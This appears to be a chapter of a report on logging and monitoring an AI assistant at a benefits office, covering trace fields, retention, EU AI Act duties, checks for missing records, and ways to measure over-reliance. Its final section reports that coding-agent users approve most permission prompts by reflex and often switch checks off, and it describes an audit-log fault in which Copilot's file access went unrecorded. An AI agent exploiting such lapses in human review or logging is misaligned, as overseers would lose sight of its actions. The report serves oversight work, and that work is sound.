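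Staff should record corrections as new entries with their own dates. If they instead overwrite "over the limit" with "qualifies" in the case file on 20 November, anyone who compares the assistant's answer with the decision will conclude that the caseworker rejected a wrong answer, when in fact she accepted it.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides common formats for telemetry so that tools from different companies can read it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets standard names for many of the fields above, including the conversation, the model requested, the model that produced the response, the provider's response ID, the retrieved documents and the tool calls. Separate fields for the two models are useful because a provider can point a general model name to a newer version.

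These fields end at the model's output, so the office has to add its own for the text on the screen, the sources opened, the decision and the outcome. It should also record the edition of each document, since the conventions' minimum is only an identifier and a relevance score. An investigator could not have found the cause of the error on 6 October from those two alone.

The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for them in May 2026. In *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, Holloran (2026) reported on 4 December that everything in it still had the status "Development", which means names can change, and advised developers to use a fixed version. One count of cached text has "cache_creation" in its name on OpenTelemetry's page and "cache_write" in Holloran's code. If a name changes, a dashboard that still uses the old one may show zero.

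Even when systems use the same name for a field, they can define it differently. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens (the units of text that a model processes) includes text already stored from earlier requests, while Anthropic's does not. If a request has 10,000 input tokens and 9,000 of them come from storage, OpenAI reports 10,000 and Anthropic reports 1,000. The office's own fields could have the same problem if, for example, one interface counts a corrected typing error as an edit and another does not, so the office needs a written definition for each field.

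Setting up recording for each new AI framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing their plans and code.

The default settings matter most for the office because they record no text. If the office installs the software without changing them, it will know that someone asked a question at 10:14 and which model replied, but not that the answer put the limit at $3,380.

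### How much text to keep, and where

OpenTelemetry lets developers record no text, put the text in the trace, or store it elsewhere with a reference in the trace. It recommends separate storage for live services that handle sensitive data or large volumes, because engineers can then look at timings and errors without access to text about clients. It has not yet documented a common format for the references, so an office that stores text separately has to define its own.

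Storage costs the benefits office very little. If each question, with its passages and answer, takes up 20 kilobytes, 10,000 questions a week take up 200 megabytes, or about 10 gigabytes a year. The main risk of keeping full text is that somebody could leak or misuse the details it contains about clients' incomes, families and health.

A summary holds less of this, but it may leave out important details. For example, the summary "Caseworker asked about income limit; assistant said family was over it" would not show that the limit was out of date. If an AI model writes the summaries, it can also introduce errors.

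Another option is to keep a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same code, and even a small change produces a different one. A hash can show that nobody has altered a stored answer, but no one can read the answer from it. It does not reliably hide short, predictable details such as a nine-digit Social Security number, which has at most a billion possible values, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match. For the office, the best choice is to store the full text separately and put a reference and a hash in the trace.

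The log's designers also have to decide whether to bring all the records together. In a central store, an analyst can join them with a single search, but one break-in exposes everything. In a federated arrangement, each system keeps its own records and shares only what an investigation needs. This limits the damage from a break-in, but every search depends on several teams, and if one team deletes its logs early, every combined record will have a gap.

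A small central index would avoid most of the drawbacks. It would hold identifiers, times, version numbers and codes for the user's action, while the text stayed in its own store and client details stayed in the case system. The office could then count, without opening any client files, how often caseworkers accepted answers that used the September edition. It would need to open files only to investigate particular cases.

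Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, would collect much less. They propose monitoring patterns across many interactions, such as sudden jumps in volume or the same wording appearing in unrelated tasks, without storing raw text or following individual users over time. They regard these limits as requirements of good design. They did not test their conceptual framework, which suits questions about how use changes across an organisation but could not show whether a caseworker accepted a wrong answer. An office that wants to measure over-reliance therefore has to keep some linked records and protect them.

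### Who can see the records, and for how long

Removing names does not make the records anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on AI agents that timestamps and activity details can help an outsider identify a user even when the identifier itself reveals nothing. A question about a family with seven children in a small town may be enough to identify the family. Developers should therefore have access only to the index, and auditors only to the text of the answers in their sample. The system should log every time someone opens a record.

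Logging also poses a risk to the caseworkers, because the fields that show whether they checked an answer would let a manager rank them by speed. If they expect this, they may open sources without reading them or take their questions to a personal account, which would make the log less accurate. The office can replace names with codes, keep the key away from line managers and rule out using the data for appraisals. But a trainer would then find it hard to identify and help a caseworker who accepts too many wrong answers.

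The retention period should depend on how long errors take to come to light. Suppose that, out of every 100 errors that the office eventually discovers, it discovers 30 within 30 days, 80 within six months and 95 within a year:

| Records kept for | Answers in storage | Errors that can still be traced, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 43,000 | 30 |
| 6 months | about 260,000 | 80 |
| 1 year | about 520,000 | 95 |

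Keeping full text for six months instead of 30 days makes 50 more errors traceable. Extending that to a year adds only 15 and doubles the client data at risk. The office might reasonably keep full text for six months and the index for longer, and suspend deletion for any case under investigation. All the systems need to follow the same schedule, because a record that loses its sources after seven days is of little use for the rest of the six months. The index should include a note when text is deleted on schedule, so that nobody later mistakes the deletion for a logging fault.

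### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum periods for keeping logs from high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use, or others use on their behalf, to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. An office that decides claims could easily be covered, but one that only helps people apply might not be and would need legal advice. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

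| Article | Who it concerns | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, following its instructions, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Run a documented post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's lifetime |

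Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

None of these three logging duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the regulation changes the dates for sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. The new date for the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for benefits, is 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems embedded in products, it is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope.

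Article 72 is less clear-cut because it is in Chapter IX, outside the sections that Cuatrecasas describes. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed, so it probably can't have much effect before the same dates. A provider should have a lawyer confirm this before relying on it.

A log can meet these requirements and still not show whether anyone relied on a wrong answer. For most systems, Article 12 states what the logs must help people do, such as identify risks and monitor the system, but does not list the fields to record. It gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must record who verified the results. It does not specifically require a benefits office to store the text on the caseworker's screen or record whether she opened a source.

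ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on logging for AI systems, could fill in some of the detail. It was a draft international standard in 2025, so anyone citing it in a contract should check whether a final edition has replaced the draft. Following it would create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only once the European Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose.

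## Checking whether the log is complete

Even a well-designed log can lose records, and nobody can tell by reading it. If the interface fails to save 600 answers in a week, the log looks like a complete record of a slightly less busy week. To find the gap, the office has to compare the log with another source that shows what it should contain. There are five ways to do this, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest.

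### Five checks

The easiest check is to compare counts between systems. Suppose that in one week the gateway logs 10,000 questions and the interface logs 9,400 displayed answers. The answers to the other 600 questions either never appeared on screen or appeared without being logged.

It also helps to compare the log with a count kept for another purpose, such as the model provider's invoice. The two numbers can differ even when the log is complete, because a question that needs the income calculator takes two calls to the model, one to request the calculation and one to write the answer. If 4,000 of the 10,000 questions used the calculator, the invoice should list 14,000 calls. An invoice for 14,500 could mean that the gateway repeated some failed calls or didn't log some questions. The counts can also match by accident, for instance if the gateway loses 200 records and stores 200 others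 twice. Neither count includes questions that caseworkers asked on their own phones.

Counts show how many records are missing but not which ones. If the interface numbers its events and the log runs 4,117, 4,118, 4,121, then two events are missing, and the times of their neighbours show roughly when they happened. The numbers must come from a separate counter because trace identifiers are random. This method misses events that never got a number, and it can miss events lost at the end of a run. If a browser numbers the events within each session and a crash loses event 7, the log ends at event 6 with no gap, even though the lost event may have been the caseworker's decision. Some gaps don't mean that a record was lost, because a program can assign a number to an operation and then cancel the operation.

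The office can find events that a system never records by sending test questions from a dummy account and checking that each one arrives in every store. A fault in the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, was discovered in a similar way. Copilot can read an organisation's files to answer a question, and the log is supposed to show that it did. On 4 July 2025 Korman, who works at the security company Pistachio, was generating log entries to test a product and noticed that the log was unreliable. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes how Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without the log showing the access. An organisation therefore could not rely on its log to find out who had seen sensitive personal data or what a departing employee had taken.

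Microsoft rated the fault "important" and told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August but had no plans to tell customers about the problem. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, another researcher had already described the fault at a security conference in August 2024. Some logs may therefore have been wrong for a year, and the fix does not restore any missing entries.

*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Redmond, 2025) describes the fault as missing file data in the audit records. If the records themselves were there, their number would have looked normal, so a test has to check the contents of each record as well as whether it arrived. *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (OECD, 2025), an entry in an incident database, describes no specific harm from the fault. This is only mildly reassuring, because an organisation would need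 the missing data to detect the harm.

Test questions cover only the routes someone thought to test, and a small number of them can easily miss an occasional fault. If a system drops 5 per cent of records at random, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 test questions will all appear in the log. With 60 questions, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

The fourth check is to measure the share of interactions whose records staff can link from the question through to the decision. Small losses in each system can add up. If six systems each lose 5 per cent of their records independently, only 73.5 per cent of interactions will have all six records. In the example week, staff can link 7,000 of 10,000 interactions, or 70 per cent. The share has to be calculated from the number of questions asked. Using the 9,400 answers in the interface log instead would give 74 per cent and leave out the other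 600 questions. The check detects broken links but counts wrong links as successes, for example when a caseworker pastes an answer into the wrong client's case note.

To find wrong links, someone has to rebuild a random sample of interactions by hand, which is the slowest check. They draw 50 interactions, read every record of each one, ask the caseworker what happened and note any differences. It also helps to draw another 50 from the decisions in the case file and ask whether the caseworker used an AI tool, because this can reveal use that the office's systems did not record. However, caseworkers may have forgotten or may not want to admit it. A sample of 50 is also small, so even if all 50 records are right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of wrong ones runs up to about 7 per cent.

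### Benavides v. Tesla: a record that nobody could find

A record may have existed even if a search doesn't find it. Tesla overlooked this in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

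Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and asked for the "snapshot", a package of data that the car's computer compiles after a crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) recounts Tesla's explanation that it searched for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In late 2024 the plaintiffs' experts recovered the data from the car's computer and discovered that the car had sent the snapshot, which had been on Tesla's servers since the crash.

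The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent, but she called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the resulting costs. It is less clear how the snapshot became so hard to find. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post story by Thadani and Siddiqui, cites a Tesla engineer's testimony that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Tesla's lawyer told the reporters that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

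Thadani and Siddiqui also report that Tesla's servers had automatically confirmed to the car that the snapshot had arrived. The benefits office can use the same kind of evidence. If each system keeps a list of what it sent and which deliveries the receiver confirmed, an investigator who can't find a record can check whether it is missing or only hard to find.

The parties also disagreed about how far McGee had relied on Autopilot. According to the court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee accepted that driving safely was his responsibility and that the car would not stop at signs. But the plaintiffs pointed to his testimony that he thought it would stop for a parked car. Tesla's records showed 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into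 drive, and resumed Autopilot. Tesla had recorded this misuse without significantly restricting his use of Autopilot, so a more complete log would not have helped unless someone had acted on it.

The recovered data did not settle the argument about reliance, because neither side's interpretation of it shows what McGee expected the car to do. A video that the plaintiffs' side made from the data showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead, less than two seconds away at 62 miles per hour. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him.

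In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Tesla was ordered to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Bloom upheld the award in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla's appeal, lists it as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026.

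### Losses linked to the outcome

At the benefits office, 3,000 of the week's 10,000 interactions lack a complete record. In the 7,000 with complete records, caseworkers rejected or changed 350 answers, an override rate of 5 per cent. The rate for the whole week could be different, depending on why the other records are incomplete.

The loss hardly matters if an overloaded server dropped records regardless of their content. The 7,000 that remain are then in effect a large random sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.5 to 5.5 per cent.

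But overriding an answer can itself break the record. A caseworker who accepts an answer clicks the copy button, which completes the record. One who doubts it may abandon the session, work out the income from a printed manual and type her own conclusion into the case file. The effect could look like this:

| | Accepted | Overridden | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
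| With a complete record | 6,650 | 350 | 7,000 |
| Share complete | 74% | 35% | 70% |

The log gives an override rate of 5 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent.

The office can look for signs of this in the gateway's records of all 10,000 questions. Suppose that 85 per cent of the 6,000 simple questions have a complete record, but only 47.5 per cent of the 4,000 questions about exceptions to the rules. The log then under-represents the harder questions. In the complete records, caseworkers overrode 3 per cent of the answers to simple questions and 10.4 per cent of the answers about exceptions. Weighting these two rates by the number of questions of each type raises the estimated override rate from 5 to 5.9 per cent. The estimate is still well below the true rate of 10 per cent because weighting cannot correct for caseworkers leaving fewer complete records when they override an answer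 to the same type of question. Equal shares of complete records would not have proved that the losses were random either, because the losses may depend on the caseworker's decision, which is missing from the log.

Some outcomes are missing because of the assistant's answers. In three of Leest and colleagues' focus groups, a system's own interventions hid the outcomes that the team needed to judge it. At the benefits office, if the assistant wrongly says that a family qualifies, the family applies and the agency's refusal exposes the error. If the assistant wrongly says that a family is over the limit, as it did on 6 October, the family may never apply, in which case the agency never rules on it. Even with a good log, the office will hear about more families wrongly told they qualify than families wrongly told they don't, unless it also checks some of the families who did not apply.

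### How far the missing records could move the result

The office can bound the true override rate in the same way as the satisfaction rate in its pop-up survey. At one extreme caseworkers accepted all 3,000 answers with incomplete records, and at the other they overrode all of them:

lowest possible rate = (350 + 0) / 10,000 = 3.5%

highest possible rate = (350 + 3,000) / 10,000 = 33.5%

The range is 30 percentage points wide because 30 per cent of the records are incomplete. Collecting more weeks of the same log would not narrow it.

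To narrow the range, the office can follow up a random sample of the 3,000. For each one, staff read the case file and ask the caseworker what she did with the answer. Suppose they follow up 200 and find 44 overrides, or 22 per cent. That suggests about 660 overrides among the 3,000. Adding the 350 in the complete records gives 1,010, or 10.1 per cent of all the week's answers. The confidence interval for the 22 per cent runs from 16.8 to 28.2 per cent, which makes the range for the whole week 8.5 to 12.0 per cent. If each case takes 15 minutes and the share of overrides stays at 22 per cent, samples of different sizes would give these ranges:

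| Cases followed up | Staff time | Range for the override rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.5% to 33.5% |
| 50 | 12.5 hours | 7.3% to 14.1% |
| 200 | 50 hours | 8.5% to 12.0% |
| 800 | 200 hours | 9.3% to 11.0% |

The first 50 cases do most of the work, and even they are enough to show that 5 per cent is too low.

The sample has to be random, because staff will be tempted to pick the cases that are easiest to trace, and those are probably most like the complete records. Staff also have to count the cases they cannot settle. Suppose they settle only 160 of the 200, and 35 of those were overrides. Treating the other 40 first as acceptances and then as overrides gives a range of 8.8 to 14.8 per cent for the overall override rate, before any allowance for sampling error. Leaving out the 40 would mean assuming that they are like the rest, which is the assumption the follow-up was meant to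 avoid.

Some interactions will have ended without a decision, perhaps because the client hung up. These need their own category because they are neither acceptances nor overrides. If the office could establish that 900 of the 3,000 ended this way, the rate would be calculated over the remaining 9,100 interactions, and the range before any further follow-up would be 3.8 to 26.9 per cent.

### What to ask for before accepting a monitoring report

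A reviewer who reads only that "caseworkers overrode 5 per cent of answers" cannot tell whether the true figure is 5 or 10 per cent. Before accepting the report, they should ask to see:

- The total number of interactions and where it comes from, with a second count from a source that the monitoring team does not control.
- The share of interactions with a complete record, broken down by week, team and type of question. If the share changed during the period, a change in the override rate may have no other cause.
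- The number of interactions behind each rate, and the range with nothing assumed about the missing ones. For the example week, the report could state: "Of 10,000 answers, 7,000 have a complete record, and caseworkers overrode 350 of those. The rate for all 10,000 is between 3.5 and 33.5 per cent. A follow-up of 200 incomplete cases narrows this to between 8.5 and 12 per cent."
- How staff chose the cases for the follow-up, and how many they could not settle.
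- The results of the test events, including the failures and the routes that nobody tested.
- A written answer from each supplier on whether its logs had any faults during the period. As Copilot's customers found, a supplier may not volunteer this.
- For any record that staff say does not exist, where they searched and whether the sending system has a confirmation of delivery.
- Ten interactions of the reviewer's own choosing, which staff then rebuild from the log while the reviewer watches.

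## Measuring reliance from users' decisions

Suppose the follow-up has put the benefits office's override rate at 10 per cent, and the audit has put the share of wrong answers at 8 per cent. The two figures look well matched, as if caseworkers were rejecting the bad answers and a few good ones. But caseworkers could also be missing every error. Out of 10,000 answers, 800 are wrong and caseworkers override 1,000, which leaves room for either of these weeks:

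| | Caseworkers catch every error | Caseworkers catch none |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overridden | 800 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 800 |
| Right answers overridden | 200 | 1,000 |
| Right answers accepted | 9,000 | 8,200 |

The acceptance rate is 90 per cent in both columns, so it doesn't distinguish them either. The agreement rate, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's answer, doesn't distinguish them either.

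*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calculates the range of possible final accuracy for yes-or-no decisions. If an AI system is right 70 per cent of the time and people follow 70 per cent of its recommendations, their final accuracy can be anything from 40 to 100 per cent, depending on which recommendations they follow. The range narrows as the system improves. If all the office's questions had yes-or-no answers, its final accuracy would be between 82 and 98 per cent. There is no correct acceptance rate to aim for, so researchers usually define over-reliance by whether the AI was right, as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) points out.

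### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

Once the office knows which answers were wrong, it can calculate two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected / all right answers

It already has most of what it needs. Experts have judged 400 randomly chosen answers, and staff can use the trace identifiers to look up what the caseworker did with each one. Where the record is incomplete, they have to ask. Suppose they find this:

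| | Accepted | Overridden | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 27 | 5 | 32 |
| Right answers | 333 | 35 | 368 |
| All | 360 | 40 | 400 |

The over-reliance rate is 84 per cent (27 out of 32), and the under-reliance rate is 9.5 per cent (35 out of 368). The office is much closer to the week in which caseworkers catch no errors.

The over-reliance rate is based on only 32 wrong answers, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 68 to 93 per cent. Pooling four such audits with the same results would narrow the interval to between 77 and 90 per cent, but it would combine four periods over which caseworkers' habits may have changed.

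### What a first answer adds

The table does not show whether the assistant misled anyone. Some of the 27 caseworkers may have known the right answer and abandoned it, while others would have made the same mistake on their own. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that telling these cases apart requires users to answer before the AI does, then see its answer and make a final decision.

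They introduced two measures based on this procedure. Relative AI reliance covers cases where the user was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance covers cases where the user was initially right and the AI was wrong.

relative AI reliance = users who switched to the AI's right answer / users who were wrong when the AI was right

relative self-reliance = users who kept their right answer / users who were right when the AI was wrong

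Both measures run from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the user's initial answer matched the AI's, because an unchanged answer then does not show whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

For example, the office picks 200 hard questions about whether a household qualifies, each with a known yes-or-no answer, and has caseworkers answer them before and after seeing the assistant's answer.

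| At first | Cases | What the caseworkers did | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | All kept their answer | 120 |
| Only the AI right | 50 | 40 switched, 10 did not | 40 |
| Only the caseworker right | 20 | 9 held firm, 11 switched | 9 |
| Both wrong | 10 | All kept their answer | 0 |
| All | 200 | | 169 |

Relative AI reliance is 40/50, or 0.80, and relative self-reliance is 9/20, or 0.45. Caseworkers usually take correct advice, but they abandon a correct answer more than half the time when the assistant contradicts it.

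Users accepted 21 of the 30 wrong outputs. In 11 of those cases, they switched from a right answer to the assistant's wrong one, so encouraging them to check before switching might have helped. In the other 10, they had already made the same mistake as the assistant, so they needed better training or a better assistant, and more confidence in their own judgement would not have helped.

The final accuracy is 169 out of 200, or 84.5 per cent. Caseworkers on their own would have scored 70 per cent, so the assistant raised their accuracy by 14.5 percentage points. But the assistant on its own would have scored 85 per cent, one case more than the final result, because caseworkers corrected nine of its errors and rejected ten of its right answers. The office therefore has no sign that human review improves accuracy, but a difference of one case could easily be chance, so it should not conclude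 that review makes accuracy worse.

Accuracy alone would not show what to fix. Suppose that at another office only 30 of the 50 switch to the right answer, but 19 of the 20 keep their right answer despite wrong advice. The final accuracy is again 84.5 per cent, with a relative AI reliance of 0.60 and a relative self-reliance of 0.95. Caseworkers there are good at resisting bad advice but reject good advice too often, so a campaign against over-reliance would target the wrong problem.

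Relative self-reliance is estimated imprecisely here because it uses so few of the cases. With only 20, the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.66. Narrowing it to about 0.10 either way would take roughly 100 such cases, which at this rate means 1,000 hard questions.

Schemmer and colleagues found nearly the opposite of the benefits office pattern when they first measured the two values. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.72, so they mostly kept their own answers, whether or not those answers were right. Highlighting the words behind the verdict raised relative AI reliance to 0.39, an increase of borderline statistical significance, and did not significantly change relative self-reliance (0.69).

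These values are not targets for a live system. The AI was 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers selected reviews on which it was right only half the time, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both need reporting, because a change to the product can improve one and harm the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

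A team that tracks only a combined score can see improvement even when people are no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of advice that people handled appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them.

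### From experiments to live systems

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments since 2018 that measured it from people's decisions, and kept 22 of 729 search results. They found three views of the concept:

- The traditional view, in 10 studies, compares the final decision with whether the AI was right. It does not need a first answer.
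- The appropriateness view, also in 10 studies, is that of Schemmer and colleagues.
- The dominance view, in 2 studies, asks whether the AI's influence made decisions better or worse.

The choice matters because the same word can refer to quite different numbers. Take the ten cases in which the caseworker and the assistant were both wrong. The traditional view counts them as over-reliance, while the appropriateness view leaves them out. The formulas in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis' review differ again, since they divide by all the cases in which the user and the AI disagreed at first. Applied to the office's 200 cases, the three calculations give:

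| Denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong outputs, or all right ones | 21/30 = 70% | 10/170 = 6% |
| Cases where only the user was right, or only the AI | 11/20 = 55% | 10/50 = 20% |
| All initial disagreements | 11/70 = 16% | 10/70 = 14% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise an over-reliance rate of 16 per cent for a tool whose users accept 70 per cent of its errors. Anyone comparing published rates should therefore ask for the counts used to calculate them.

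The participants and procedures in these studies also differ greatly from those in a benefits office. Of the 22 studies, 20 had participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, and 20 used novices, mostly crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks). Seven simulated the AI. A caseworker knows the rules, has a client waiting and usually asks the assistant because she has not worked out the answer. She could over-rely on it less than a novice would because she knows more, or more than a novice would because she is in a hurry, and the experiments cannot show which. As Raees and Papangelis point out, most of the experiments also looked at single sessions with clear right and wrong answers. They therefore provide little evidence about how reliance changes over months, or how people respond to an answer that is partly right.

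The biggest obstacle in live use is the lack of a first answer from the user. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before the AI does. They also warn that people who have committed to an answer may stick to it for that reason alone.

The office could ask caseworkers for a first answer in a random sample of cases. If the assistant held back its answer to one question in 50 until the caseworker had given her own, the office would collect 200 first answers a week. But most would be on easy questions, where the caseworker and the assistant agree, so it would take many weeks to collect enough disagreements. Caseworkers may also check the assistant's answer more carefully when they have their own to defend. The office can test for this by comparing the over-reliance rate in these cases with the rate for similar questions asked in the normal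 way.

Another option is to do without first answers. For yes-or-no questions, Schoeffer and colleagues show that three totals are enough to work out how many right and wrong outputs users accepted. They are the AI's accuracy, the acceptance rate and the accuracy of the final decisions. The calculation starts with the share of all cases in which users accepted a right output:

right and accepted = (AI accuracy + acceptance rate + final accuracy − 100%) / 2

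In the 200 cases, caseworkers accepted 181 outputs, or 90.5 per cent. The formula gives (85 + 90.5 + 84.5 − 100) / 2 = 80 per cent, or 160 cases in which the accepted output was correct. The other 21 accepted outputs must have been wrong, which matches the count in the table.

This method is useful when an office has totals but can't link individual answers to decisions. All three totals have to come from the same cases, and small errors in them can change the result. If the final accuracy were really 82.5 per cent, the over-reliance rate would be 77 per cent instead of 70. The method also can't separate the 11 right answers that caseworkers abandoned from the 10 mistakes that they and the assistant both made, so it can't be used to calculate either of Schemmer and colleagues' measures.

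For work with no single decision to compare, *Offloading Score* (2026) measures reliance by comparing how someone worked with the AI against how the work could have gone otherwise. Higher scores went with poorer understanding of the finished system, but the correlation was weak (−0.145). One cluster of users relied heavily on the tool, apparently to learn, and still understood the system well, so heavy use is not in itself a problem. Questionnaires cannot replace behavioural data, since users' own ratings of their reliance correlated only moderately (0.425) with how often they followed the AI's advice in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

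### Override rate and override accuracy

Most operators will fall back on telemetry, where acceptance can look like a sign of trust. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a prototype chatbot that estimates the user's trust during use, mainly from whether they adopt its outputs and to a lesser extent from their ratings. It warns of over-trust when this estimate is too far above an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. The trustworthiness estimate depends on an observer's judgements, which do not measure whether the output is right, so a user who accepts a series of right answers could get a warning. The prototype is an interesting testbed for trust estimates, but it can't measure over-reliance.

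The override rate is much more useful alongside override accuracy, the share of overrides in which the AI was wrong. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) describes the two as core indicators of calibrated trust in research on organisations. In the benefits office's audit, caseworkers overrode 40 answers, 5 of which were wrong, so their override accuracy was 12.5 per cent.

If caseworkers overrode answers at random, about 8 per cent of their overrides would hit an error, because 8 per cent of all answers are wrong. The actual figure was 12.5 per cent, but its confidence interval runs from about 5 to 26 per cent, so the office cannot rule out that its caseworkers do no better than chance. In the 200 hard cases, they overrode 19 answers and were right 9 times, which is 47 per cent, against the 15 per cent expected by chance. On those questions, they could clearly tell some wrong answers from right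 ones.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the auditors should also check whether the caseworker's replacement for the assistant's answer is correct. A caseworker who replaces a wrong income limit with another wrong limit has spotted the error without fixing it.

Young, who works at a consultancy, proposes recording whether each piece of an AI agent's work went through without review, or whether a person accepted, overrode, took over or abandoned it. He has not implemented this, partly because production systems often don't record the link between an output and a later human action. He also warns that a team that has stopped checking the agent's work would score very well on his own adoption measures, with many completed tasks and no overrides.

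A low override rate can be appropriate if the AI is nearly always right, but a high rate can be appropriate too. Young cites a pooled estimate that clinicians override close to 90 per cent of the alerts from clinical decision-support systems, with studies ranging from 49 to 96 per cent. Clinicians could be right to dismiss nine alerts in ten if that many were irrelevant to the patient.

### How often people approve what coding agents do

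Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with some independence, provide some of the best field data on approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic says this rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

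The 97 per cent approval rate is not enough to determine whether Anthropic's users catch dangerous commands. If 5 in every 1,000 prompts were for a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would reject only those 5 and approve 99.5 per cent, which is more than Anthropic's users do. A reviewer who approved all 5 dangerous commands and rejected 30 harmless ones would approve 97 per cent, the same as Anthropic's users.

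The figure also leaves out actions that no longer prompt the user. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. If the least careful users have turned the prompts off, the remaining approvals come from a more careful group.

Users do, however, reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. This is evidence that they read plans more closely, but a user can also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind. The gap between 3 and 39 per cent therefore reflects differences in what users are judging as well as in how much attention they pay.

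Anthropic got a much clearer answer by testing a case in which it knew the right response. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is strong evidence that people approve prompts reflexively, although the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these prompts with an automated check.

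Changes in users' decisions as they gain experience are harder to interpret. According to Blockchain News, earlier research by Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

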